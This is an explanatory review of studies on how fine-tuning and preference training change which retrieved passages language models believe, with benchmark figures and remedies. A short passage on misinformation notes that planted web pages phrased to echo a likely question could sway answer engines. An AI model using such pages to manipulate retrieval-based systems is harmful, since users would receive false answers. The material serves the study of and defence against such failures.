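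A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to reproduce example responses to instructions. Next, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and receives a reward when a program can confirm that an answer is right, as it can for many mathematics problems.

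### Four models and three datasets

For Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 1B, Wangsajaya and colleagues used public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These were available only for the end of each training stage. To follow changes within a stage, the researchers fine-tuned a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the same SFT and DPO data as OLMo 2 1B, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps during SFT and every 250 during DPO. They left out RLVR for this model because it would have taken about 344 hours, compared with 24 for SFT and 6 for DPO.

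The readers answered 8,067 questions from ConflictQA, 1,064 from Context-Reliance and 5,490 from DRUID. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) created the Context-Reliance questions for *Context-Parametric Inversion*, a study of how SFT affects context use. The contexts for these questions give false answers. In one, the Afghan government moves its capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030.

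On ConflictQA and Context-Reliance, an answer counts as accurate if it matches the context ("Herat", not "Kabul"), so accuracy measures context use. The context doesn't always conflict with what the model has learned, though, because a model with a billion parameters may never have learned many of the real answers. On DRUID, an answer is accurate if it matches the crowdworkers' verdict on the claim, which a reader could reach from memory.

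### AUROC as a measure of sensitivity

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen context the reader used has a higher value of a cue than a randomly chosen context it did not use. A tie counts as half.

For example, suppose a reader used three contexts with Jaccard similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and did not use two others with similarities of 0.15 and 0.05. Pairing each used context with each unused one gives six pairs. The used context has the higher similarity in every pair except 0.10 and 0.15, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

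An AUROC of 0.5 means that the cue does not predict which contexts the reader used. An AUROC of 0.17 indicates as strong a relationship as 0.83, but in the opposite direction. If the AUROC for length falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the reader has developed a preference for short contexts, whereas a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 means that it has lost a preference for long ones.

The estimates are less precise when a reader uses nearly every context. At 85% accuracy on Context-Reliance, only about 160 unused contexts remain for comparison. The margin of error on an AUROC near 0.5 is then about 0.05, compared with about 0.02 on the larger ConflictQA. Comparisons between checkpoints should be somewhat more precise because every checkpoint answers the same questions.

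### What changed during SFT

Wangsajaya and colleagues report that during SFT, AUROC rose for Jaccard similarity and fell for perplexity and context length in all four models on all three datasets. They chart the AUROC values without printing them, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size. The four models are also not independent tests, because two had the same SFT data and the researchers took the other models' checkpoints from a single library.

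The paper's abstract lists "high length" among the features that SFT makes models favour, but its results and conclusion describe a shift towards shorter contexts. The falling AUROC supports the latter, so "high length" is probably a mistake.

A fine-tuned model won't necessarily favour the shortest possible statement of an answer. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, a broader term for training on instructions. The tuned models were less likely than the untuned ones to follow a false context when it tersely substituted one fact for another. When a coherent passage presented the false fact with evidence, the difference nearly disappeared, and both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time. Instruction tuning therefore increased the advantage of the fuller text in that comparison. The two findings are compatible if tuned models are more likely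 to use a passage with some supporting detail, but use passages less reliably as they get longer.

The type of task could also affect the result for length. Goyal and colleagues' conflict tests include biographies with altered details, passages about invented world events, and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. If Context-Reliance combines several of these, its longer and shorter contexts may belong to different tasks. A model that improved on the task with shorter contexts would then appear to have learned to rely more on short contexts.

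### More sensitivity without more accuracy

Llama 3.2 1B did not become more accurate as it grew more sensitive to cues. Throughout SFT and DPO, its accuracy stayed between roughly 80% and 90% on ConflictQA and Context-Reliance. It was about 50% on DRUID, where guessing among three verdicts would give 33%.

Sensitivity can rise without a change in accuracy if gains on some contexts cancel losses on others. Suppose a model is given 500 contexts with high similarity to the query and 500 with low similarity, and uses 85% of each group. The AUROC for predicting use from similarity is 0.5. If the model uses 92% of the first group and 78% of the second after fine-tuning, its accuracy is still 85%, but the AUROC rises to 0.64.

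Wangsajaya and colleagues interpret their result as a shortcut, in which the model uses a context only when it is easy to understand and doesn't genuinely assess whether it is relevant. The first part is too strong, because a model that uses 80% to 90% of its contexts must be using many of the harder ones too. The two question-answering datasets can't establish the second part, because nearly all their contexts are relevant and supply an answer, leaving few cases that could show whether a model has stopped assessing relevance. DRUID does include relevant passages that don't settle the claim being checked, but accuracy is a weaker measure of context use on DRUID than on the other datasets.

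Each AUROC also measures only one cue, so the three shifts may not reflect separate preferences. Jaccard similarity tends to fall as a context gets longer, so a preference for short contexts can look like a preference for similar ones. If four contexts of different lengths all contained every word of the query, a reader that used the two shortest only because of their length would have an AUROC of 0 for length and 1 for similarity.

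Perplexity also depends partly on content, so if SFT made a model more likely to reject claims to which it assigned low probability, the model would seem to have learned to prefer fluent writing.

To separate similarity from length, researchers could compare used and unused contexts of similar length, as Nakayashiki and Watanabe did with highlighted sentences. A regression on all the features at once could also help. Wangsajaya and colleagues report neither, so their measurements show that used contexts increasingly had these features, but not which features affected the model's choice.

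### Why SFT might teach a shortcut

Wangsajaya and colleagues examined the cues in the DPO data but not in the SFT data, so they can't say what in the SFT examples produced the shift. Goyal and colleagues describe in more detail how SFT changes context use in general. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on three common instruction datasets and tested the models every 50 steps.

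During fine-tuning, the models' use of false contexts rose and then fell, a pattern Goyal and colleagues call context-parametric inversion. When Llama 2 trained on a dataset called TULU, the share of passages about invented world events that it followed rose from about 40% to almost 90% early in training, then gradually declined. Across all the conflict tests, the share rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. The model's scores on standard benchmarks kept improving, so it was not getting worse at everything.

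They attribute the decline to training examples with a redundant context. If a context says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, a model needs that context to answer which instrument she played. If the same sentence is about Einstein, the model can answer from memory. They call the first kind of example context-critical.

Three filtering experiments on Llama 2 support this explanation. The training data was Alpaca, another instruction dataset.

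- The researchers removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or their capitals. The model's use of false contexts about capitals still fell, so the cause was not simply that it had memorised more facts about capitals.
- They kept only the 30% or so of examples that came with a context. The decline still occurred, so a shortage of such examples was not the whole cause either.
- They removed the 25% of examples whose responses the model found most predictable without the context. This time there was almost no decline.

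The same 25% filter eliminated the decline when the model trained on SQuAD. Training on a dataset can therefore teach a model to rely on its memory even when, as in SQuAD, every passage contains the answer word for word.

Goyal and colleagues also worked out how this could happen in a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer. Its input is a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". It scores each possible answer as a weighted sum:

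score = a₁ × support from the context + a₂ × support from the subject + a₃ × support from the relation

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ measure how much attention the model gives to each part of the input, and they add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more probable. An example affects the weights more when the model is still getting it wrong. Its effect is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for the correct answer.

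If 60 context-critical examples have p = 0.05 and 40 redundant ones have p = 0.60, the first group pulls attention towards the context with a total strength of 60 × 0.95, or 57. The second group pulls it towards the subject, which at this point predicts the answer better than the context does, with a total strength of 40 × 0.40, or 16. The model therefore learns to use the context. Once p reaches 0.95 for the first group and 0.80 for the second, the pulls are 3 and 8, and attention starts to move back to the subject.

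The proof covers only the first two steps of training and relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the redundant examples do not outnumber the context-critical ones. In Llama 2, average attention to the context did rise and then fall during fine-tuning, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the model's change in behaviour.

Later studies give partial support. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, applied further SFT to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, with and without contexts that contradicted its memory. Among answers that matched either the context or the model's memory, they measured the share that matched the context. In their main runs on CounterFact, this share rose from 55.8% to 58.3% after training without conflicts and to 62.0% after training on a mixture with 78% conflicts. Over four repeated runs, the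 conflict mixture scored an average of 4.4 points higher than training without conflicts. This fits the idea that examples a model can't answer from memory do more to teach context use, although training without conflicts did not reduce context use here.

In comparisons of finished models, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that most base models, which have had no instruction tuning, followed contradictory contexts at least as often as their tuned versions. One exception was Qwen3 8B, whose tuned version agreed with the context 18.1% more often.

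In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that models lost some of their ability to use supplied text after SFT. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on a supplied text, and suggested that this teaches models to give less weight to the user's words. Goyal and colleagues' second experiment suggests that adding more examples with a context would not be enough to prevent this loss if many of those contexts were redundant.

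### From using less context to using easier context

Goyal and colleagues' account explains why SFT could teach a model to use some contexts and ignore others. Their results don't explain a preference for contexts that are short, fluent or similar to the query, because the study measured only how often models followed a context. But a model might learn simple signals of when a context is worth using. If the contexts in the SFT data tend to share more words with the query when they are needed, word overlap would be one such signal. This link between the two papers is plausible, but neither tests it.

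The closest evidence comes from translation. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models on prompts that contained example translations followed by a new sentence to translate. One model was trained only with examples that resembled the new sentence. When later given random examples, it sometimes copied one of their translations word for word instead of translating the new sentence. In one case, the copied example and the new sentence shared only the word "Iraq". A second model, trained with examples of low, medium and high similarity, translated that sentence properly.

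The copying cases illustrate how SFT data can make a shallow match useful during training and harmful afterwards, although copying a translation is a different error from following a passage. A similar experiment with readers would vary how often similarity identifies the useful context in the SFT data, then check whether AUROC for similarity also changes.

Goyal and colleagues' results also fit poorly with those of Wangsajaya and colleagues in one respect. In the newer study, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy stayed at 80% to 90% on Context-Reliance, which Goyal and colleagues had built to reveal the rise and fall. That study saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, so it could have missed an early peak. It also used a different model and different training data. Models may also become more sensitive to cues without using context less.

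### How DPO changed the preferences

DPO returned Llama 3.2 1B's sensitivities to roughly their levels before SFT, but further increased Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity to Jaccard similarity. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this difference to the two models' different preference data.

The explanation depends on what DPO rewards. Training increases the following margin, where "before" refers to a fixed reference model, normally the one that SFT produced:

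margin = ln(chosen now ÷ chosen before) − ln(rejected now ÷ rejected before)

Each term inside the brackets is the probability that the model gives to a whole response. The margin is ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39, if the chosen response's probability doubles and the rejected one's halves, but zero if both double. Favouring a feature therefore increases the margin only when the chosen and rejected responses differ in it. If chosen responses are usually longer, for example, a model can do this by favouring long responses. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which preference training mainly taught models to write longer responses.

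The table gives the averages that Wangsajaya and colleagues report for the two sets of preference data.

| Measure | Difference, Llama 3.2 1B data | Difference, Llama 3.1 8B data | Chosen, 1B | Rejected, 1B | Chosen, 8B | Rejected, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity to the query | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.161 |
| Query-entity overlap | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.409 | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.354 |
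| Flesch reading ease | 6.3 | 211.0 | 46.5 | 40.1 | 45.3 | −165.7 |
| Context length (characters) | −0.1 | 22.0 | 1,844.4 | 1,844.5 | 1,727.3 | 1,705.3 |
| Query length (characters) | 0 | 0 | 946.3 | 946.3 | 910.3 | 910.3 |

The researchers say that after DPO, a cue's AUROC was generally above 0.5 when the difference was positive and below 0.5 when it was negative. This pattern held on ConflictQA and Context-Reliance but was less consistent on DRUID.

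DPO weakened one model's preference for similar contexts and strengthened the other's, although chosen responses were more similar to the query than rejected ones in both datasets. The direction of this difference therefore can't explain the opposite effects, but its size might. The difference was 0.031 for the 8B model, about four times as large as for the 1B model. But the models also had different parameter counts and SFT data, so this single comparison can't identify the cause. The differences in query-entity overlap were much closer, at 0.033 and 0.041. If the size of the difference explains DPO's effect, DPO should have changed both models' use of that cue similarly, but the paper doesn't discuss this comparison.

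The table is also a weak test of the claim about signs. Excluding query length, seven of its eight differences are positive, and the eighth is a tenth of a character in responses averaging 1,844 characters. Any two models with AUROC values above 0.5 for these cues, for whatever reason, would match the prediction almost perfectly.

Another problem is that the "context" in the table seems to be the response. Query length is identical in the chosen and rejected columns, as it would be for two responses to the same prompt. If the context is the response, DPO taught the models which responses to write, while AUROC measured which contexts they used. Training on responses might still affect which contexts a model uses. For instance, a model trained to repeat the query's words in its responses might answer more easily from a context that already contains them. The researchers did not test this.

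### An implausible readability score

The rejected responses for Llama 3.1 8B have an average Flesch score of −165.7. At 1.5 syllables per word, prose would need about 242 words per sentence to score that low. The responses average about 1,700 characters, so a typical response would have to be a single sentence.

A few corrupted or unusual responses are a more likely cause. If a program counts a long string of characters as one word with 250 syllables, the Flesch formula gives it a score of about −20,900. If 1% of the rejected responses scored that low and the rest averaged 45.3, like the chosen ones, the overall average would be about −165. Computer code, tables or text in a language without spaces could all produce such strings. The median would be much more informative than the mean.

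Wangsajaya and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs, so a few extreme scores have limited influence on the result. The test can show that the differences tend to go in one direction, but not that a typical chosen response was anywhere near 211 points easier to read. The appendix also describes all the differences in the table as significant, which cannot be true of query length.

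### What reinforcement learning added

In the three models trained with RLVR, it mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects. Wangsajaya and colleagues had expected this because both methods limit how far a model can move from its starting point. But this limit is a weak reason to expect the same preferences, since DPO learns from pairs of responses and RLVR learns from whether an answer is correct. The direction may have persisted simply because RLVR changed little.

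*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one of the same models. In a test of recalling information from the prompt, the model failed 194 times out of 400 before fine-tuning, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The test didn't measure surface cues, but the results suggest that SFT changed how this model used its prompt far more than the later stages did.

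In another test by Gupta and Gupta, reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 1.5B's F1 on ordinary questions from 0.442 to 0.563. Over four runs, the model's tendency to follow contexts that contradicted its memory rose by an average of 0.6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Training rewarded correct answers, which a model can often give on ordinary questions without choosing between a context and its memory.

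### Balanced preference data

Wangsajaya and colleagues recommend balancing the preference data so that chosen and rejected responses have the same surface characteristics, which would stop DPO from rewarding a cue directly. A developer could select pairs in which the two responses are about equally long, readable and similar to the query, or rewrite one response to match the other.

They did not train a model on data balanced for this purpose. Their evidence for the idea is that Llama 3.2 1B, whose data had a smaller difference in similarity, lost the preference it had learned in SFT. But the margin that DPO increases does not obviously explain this loss. If the chosen and rejected responses are equally similar to the query, similarity does not affect the margin, so the preference should stay roughly where SFT left it. Balanced data should prevent DPO from strengthening a preference, but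 removing an existing one may require examples that penalize it.

Such examples could pair two contradictory contexts with a question their evidence can settle. The rejected response would follow the passage that merely repeats the query's words, and the chosen one would follow the passage with better evidence. The set would also need cases where the passage more similar to the query is right. Otherwise the model could learn another shortcut, avoiding similar passages.

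DPO can change context use when the preference pairs target it. Gupta and Gupta trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 4,500 pairs from ConFiQA, a dataset with contexts that contradict a model's memory. The share of answers that followed the context rose from 58.6% to 96.4% on ConFiQA questions, but only from 55.8% to 64.6% on CounterFact. Training against a surface cue might also work much better on questions that resemble the training data than on others.

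Balancing also has drawbacks. A chosen response may be easier to read because it is better written, so removing every difference in readability would remove some of what models should learn from the preference data. Matching responses on one cue can also undo the match on another.

A fair test would need to separate the effect of DPO from what the model had already learned in SFT. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which studies the values that models express, uses a design that could be adapted. It compares SFT alone with four longer sequences, which add DPO, reinforcement learning or both in either order. The researchers usually balanced the data in every stage before the last, so that most models entered the final stage without a strong preference. For context use, the simplest version would train two copies of one SFT checkpoint with DPO, one on balanced pairs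 and the other on pairs in which the chosen response is consistently more similar to the query.

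## When the preferred context is wrong, and what has been done about it

If fine-tuning teaches a model to use easy contexts, the harm depends on how often those contexts are wrong. The paired passages in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* allow a rough estimate for one model. Researchers have also tested several ways to help models handle false passages, but most of these change how much a model relies on context in general, without stopping it from following a surface cue.

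### How a reader loses a correct answer

The TriviaQA question about Pakistan's capital between 1959 and 1967 shows how a reader can lose an answer it was able to find.

1. GPT-3.5 writes a passage that begins "Between 1959 and 1967, the capital of Pakistan was Karachi." The sentence has ten different words. Nine of them also appear in the question, and the tenth is the false answer.
2. A search returns a passage that gives the right answer indirectly. It mentions a temporary move to Rawalpindi, then one to Islamabad after the essential development work there.
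3. GPT-3.5 reads each passage alone. It answers "Karachi" from the first and "Rawalpindi" from the second.
4. GPT-3.5 reads both passages together and answers "Karachi".

The third step shows that the model could extract the right answer. The question also supports that answer, because it mentions that Islamabad was under construction, which fits a temporary move. The generated passage goes on to describe Karachi's size and location, which are irrelevant to the dates. But to use the clue in the question, the model has to recognise that "being built" and "development work" refer to the same thing, whereas the Karachi sentence nearly repeats the question. Either that sentence's similarity to the question or its plainness could explain the error.

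### Answers lost and won

GPT-4 often made this kind of error on Natural Questions when it read both a retrieved passage and one it had written itself. On 763 questions, it answered correctly from the retrieved passage alone but not from its own. Given both passages, it answered about 135 of these questions correctly. On about 563 it gave the answer from its own passage, and on the rest its answer matched neither passage.

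The same preference also led to many correct answers. On another 1,120 questions, only the generated passage led to the right answer, and GPT-4 got about 1,023 of them right when given both passages.

| What GPT-4 read | Correct where the retrieved passage was right | Correct where the generated passage was right | Total of 1,883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage only | 763 | 0 | 763 |
| Generated passage only | 0 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
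| Both | 135 | 1,023 | 1,158 |

Adding generated passages to a search system would therefore have gained a net 395 answers, despite the 628 losses. Adding search results to a system that already used generated passages would have gained only 38. These figures cover only the conflicting questions, about 15% of the total, so they don't show the effect on the whole collection.

Whether the preference helps depends on how often the generated passage is the right one. Let g be that share of the conflicting questions. If GPT-4's success rates stay the same, its accuracy with both passages is

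0.913g + 0.177(1 − g)

With the retrieved passage alone, its accuracy is 1 − g. The two are equal when g is about 0.47. Here g was 0.59, so adding the generated passages raised accuracy.

The result could reverse if a weaker model generates the passages. When Llama 2 7B wrote them for GPT-4, the generated passage was right on 600 of the conflicting questions and the retrieved one on 1,627. At the success rates above, GPT-4 would answer about 836 correctly with both passages, compared with 1,627 using the retrieved passages alone. The actual loss was probably somewhat smaller, because GPT-4 favoured Llama's passages less than its own. But even on questions where GPT-4's own memory matched neither passage, it gave Llama's wrong answer 62% of the time and the correct retrieved answer 26% of the time.

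### How often models give up a correct answer

A single false document can also override what a model already knows. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each model answered first without a document, then with one in which the researchers had left the answer intact or changed it by a chosen amount, for example by multiplying a drug dose by 0.1 to 10.

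The table separates cases in which only the model's own answer was right from cases in which only the document was right.

| Model | Followed the document when only its own answer was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
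| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate at which models override correct knowledge as over 60%, but this is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Elsewhere, the paper reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, half the figure in the table, apparently because this measure also counts cases where the document was right.

The models followed a false document less often when its answer was further from the truth and when they had given their own answer a higher probability. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of about 1 to 4.5 points in how often they followed the document, depending on the subject.

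These results concern plausibility and confidence. Changing one number or name barely alters a document's length, wording or fluency, so the test cannot show whether these features make false documents more persuasive.

The CUB benchmark, which Hagström and colleagues first released in 2025, includes the newer GPT-4.1. On short false sentences from CounterFact, GPT-4.1 followed the context 25.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini did so 2.6% of the time, and Command A, which Cohere designed for RAG, did so every time. On Natural Questions passages with a false answer swapped in, GPT-4.1 followed the context 54.2% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with ClashEval's because it includes questions that GPT-4.1 could not answer from memory. Together, the results still suggest that newer models do not reliably reject false contexts, and that how often they follow them varies greatly with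 the model and the text.

### Misinformation and pages written for answer engines

Answer engines search for pages and write a reply from what they find. In 2024, Google's AI summaries told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Wu and colleagues presume that the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages.

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) give a less absurd example from September 2025. They asked Perplexity, an answer engine unrelated to the measure of the same name, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It retrieved reliable documents with differing views, but replied that everyone should, without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies. Both examples show how an answer can conceal weaknesses or disagreements in its sources, but not that a surface cue caused the problem.

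A website owner who wants an answer engine to use a page could put a likely question in the heading and answer it in the first sentence. Experiments by Wan and colleagues suggest that this could work, since quoting the question and adding a plain answer both made web pages more persuasive to models. This format may also make accurate pages more useful to readers, but a false page can use it just as easily.

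Tan and colleagues warn that a preference for generated passages could make RAG systems susceptible to misinformation written by language models. They infer this from their results and didn't test misinformation from the web. In their experiments, a model wrote each generated passage for the exact question, and the reader model always received it. A false web page can influence the answer only if it happens to address the question and ranks well in the search.

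Whether a person or a model wrote a passage may also matter less than how directly it addresses the query. When Chen and colleagues compared human passages with a model's close paraphrases of them, readers showed no general preference for the paraphrases. If that result holds for web pages, a false page that a person wrote to match a query could be as persuasive as a generated one. Anyone who deliberately planted such pages could exploit the preference for directness, and filters that detect only machine-written text would miss some of them.

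### Changing how much a model relies on context

CUB tests seven techniques for changing how models use context. Its 11 models include GPT-4.1, Command A and several sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model receives a single context, which is correct, false or irrelevant, although some "conflicting" passages in the fact-checking data lack enough evidence rather than being false.

The main score measures whether a model uses relevant contexts and ignores irrelevant ones, not whether its answers are correct. A model earns a point for giving the answer in a relevant context, even if that answer is false. With an irrelevant context, it earns a point for repeating the answer it gave without any context, even if that answer was wrong.

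The difference between following the context and answering correctly is clearest for GPT-4.1 on CounterFact. A new prompt raised how often the model followed false contexts from 25.7% to 95.6%, but its accuracy on them fell from 72.7% to 4.4%. This change is useful when a user asks about a fictional world or supplies a genuine update, but seriously harmful when the context is misinformation.

The table gives both measures for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on Natural Questions.

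| Technique | Follows a correct context | Follows a false context | Correct despite a false context | Keeps its answer with an irrelevant context | Correct with an irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 65.0% | 19.8% | 31.0% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 59.6% | 52.7% | 8.1% | 48.1% | 35.3% |
| New prompt | 75.8% | 66.7% | 20.3% | 29.1% | 46.0% |
| Multi-agent | 66.1% | 52.2% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 40.9% |
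| PH3, towards context | 75.3% | 64.4% | 18.5% | 26.9% | 44.1% |
| PH3, towards memory | 76.4% | 66.1% | 20.1% | 30.9% | 47.7% |
| COIECD | 76.2% | 60.1% | 25.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| ACD | 76.3% | 62.1% | 25.0% | 44.6% | 49.3% |

The multi-agent technique uses separate copies of a model to check whether the context is relevant and whether the answer follows it. PH3 suppresses the attention components that favour either memory or context. COIECD and ACD compare the model's probabilities with and without the context and combine them in different ways.

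With the multi-agent technique, the model kept its original answer for more than twice the share of irrelevant contexts, but it answered fewer of those questions correctly. Some contexts labelled irrelevant may have been useful. Hagström and colleagues found that 244 of them (14%) led at least five of nine models to switch to the correct answer.

COIECD and ACD did better here, increasing accuracy with false or irrelevant contexts without reducing it with correct ones. But ACD made some other models less accurate when the context was correct. Pythia 6.9B's accuracy, for example, fell from 52.7% to 43.8%. No technique in the benchmark gave the best results for every type of context.

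None of the seven techniques is designed to remove a preference for length, similarity or fluency. The researchers measured how such features correlated with the score, but the links were weak. Without any technique, models used longer Natural Questions passages slightly less, with correlations of −0.20 for correct passages and −0.21 for false ones. Correlations with query overlap on Natural Questions and DRUID ranged from −0.13 to 0.03. CUB gives models one context at a time, so we can infer little from these figures about how a model chooses between two passages.

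Wu and colleagues also tried a correction in which the model answers once from memory and once with the document. The correction computes each answer's average token probability, finds its percentile among answers produced the same way, and keeps the answer with the higher percentile.

For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on ClashEval from 61.5% to 75.4%. When the reported error rates are converted to the two types of case in the table above, the share of correct answers it gave up for a false document fell from about 61% to 21%, while the share of wrong answers it kept despite a correct document rose from about 4% to 17%. By these two errors alone, the correction helps when the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of these cases. ClashEval contains far more false documents than an ordinary search would return, so in normal use the gain could be much smaller, or accuracy could even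 fall.

### Training a model to explain its answer

Changing how much a model relies on its memory rather than the context doesn't determine which of two conflicting contexts it should believe. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for 1,510 questions that each had a single factual answer. Human annotators found more than one possible answer in the results for about a quarter of the questions.

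The annotators chose the answer they believed and wrote a sentence explaining why. They most often relied on the majority of the search results, though they also considered the source and their own knowledge. A strict majority rule would leave many questions unsettled, because only 29% of the questions with conflicting answers had one that at least half of the results supported.

The researchers then fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, on almost 700 of the questions. They compared four kinds of training and tested each version on the remaining questions.

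| What the training examples asked for | Exact answers, conflicting results | Exact answers, no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 44.4% | 51.3% |
| An answer by majority vote | 44.4% | 55.9% |
| The misleading passages, then an answer | 38.2% | 49.0% |
| An explanation, then an answer | 47.3% | 57.3% |

Explanations raised accuracy on conflicting questions by 2.9 points, only about six more correct answers out of 207. The gain was twice as large on questions without a conflict, so the training may have improved question answering in general.

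A second test supports this interpretation. For another set of questions, the researchers replaced the answers in half of the search results with false ones. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the model trained on explanations and by 4.6 points for the model trained on answers alone. The first model was more accurate throughout but hardly more resistant to the false results.

Prompting other models to explain themselves, with one example, had mixed effects. On conflicting questions, Claude 3 Sonnet improved from 35.8% to 40.1%, while GPT-4o fell from 42.5% to 38.7%. (The paper's description of the experiment names GPT-4o mini, but its results name GPT-4o.)

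An explanation might help a model detect that a passage repeats the question without giving evidence, or it might only justify a choice the model would have made anyway. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether their training reduced reliance on length, similarity or fluency, so it is unclear which happened.

### Detecting conflicts that an answer ignores

A system can also reveal a conflict without resolving it. ConflictScore splits a response into separate claims and uses a language model to check each claim against every document. The document can support the claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. Two scores summarise the result:

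CS-C = claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents ÷ all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of: contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a response to the Orwick query says only that Anna Lind designed the bridge. Passage A supports this and passage B contradicts it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.5. If the response instead says that sources disagree about whether Lind or Holm designed it, both passages can count as support, and both scores fall to zero.

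The labelling works well on ready-made conflicts. In 2,293 examples from earlier datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90% of the conflicts and correctly labelled 98% of the examples without one. It did less well on the web pages that Wan and colleagues had collected, where it correctly labelled only 84% of the examples without a conflict.

Asking models to acknowledge disagreement had little effect on the scores. Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 reports each from conflicting web pages. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims lowered GPT-5.4 mini's CS-C from 0.513 to 0.502 but raised Qwen3 32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. The scoring may partly explain this, because a balanced report that attributes one view to each source could become several one-sided claims when the program splits it up.

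Feeding detected conflicts back to a model was more useful. In a test on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that targets common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first answered using search results, then answered again after being shown any conflicts its answer had ignored. Its overall accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only prompted to consider the evidence. On the questions with a detected conflict, the feedback corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong.

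GPT-4.1 mini improved much less, from 84.2% to 85.2%. On its conflicting questions, the feedback corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and made 8 of 207 right answers wrong.

ConflictScore could expose the disagreement in the Pakistan example, because one passage supports "Karachi" and the other contradicts it, but it doesn't show which passage is correct. It counts all documents equally, so CS-R can even score a repeated error better than the correct answer. If a search returned nine copies of a false passage naming Peter Holm and one correct passage naming Anna Lind, a response naming Holm would have a CS-R of 0.1, while the correct response would have 0.9. Both would have a CS-C of 1.

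One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer because several apparently authoritative documents said that chewing was illegal too.

### Testing whether a remedy reduces reliance on a cue

The closest tested remedy for reliance on a surface cue is the training that Schuster and colleagues used to reduce the effect of repetition. Wangsajaya and colleagues proposed balanced preference data, which would target length, similarity or readability directly, but they did not test it. Corrections to retrievers can change which passages the language model receives, but they don't change the model's preferences among them.

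Overall accuracy is a poor test of such a remedy. The reader in the earlier example follows word overlap on 40% of questions. It is right 91% of the time when overlap points to the correct passage, but 51% of the time when it points to the wrong one. If training halves its reliance on overlap, its accuracy falls to 88% in the first case and rises to 68% in the second.

The training raises overall accuracy only from 83% to 84% when overlap points to the correct passage on 80 of 100 questions, but from 63% to 74% when false pages have reduced that number to 30. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for questions where overlap points to the correct passage and questions where it doesn't.
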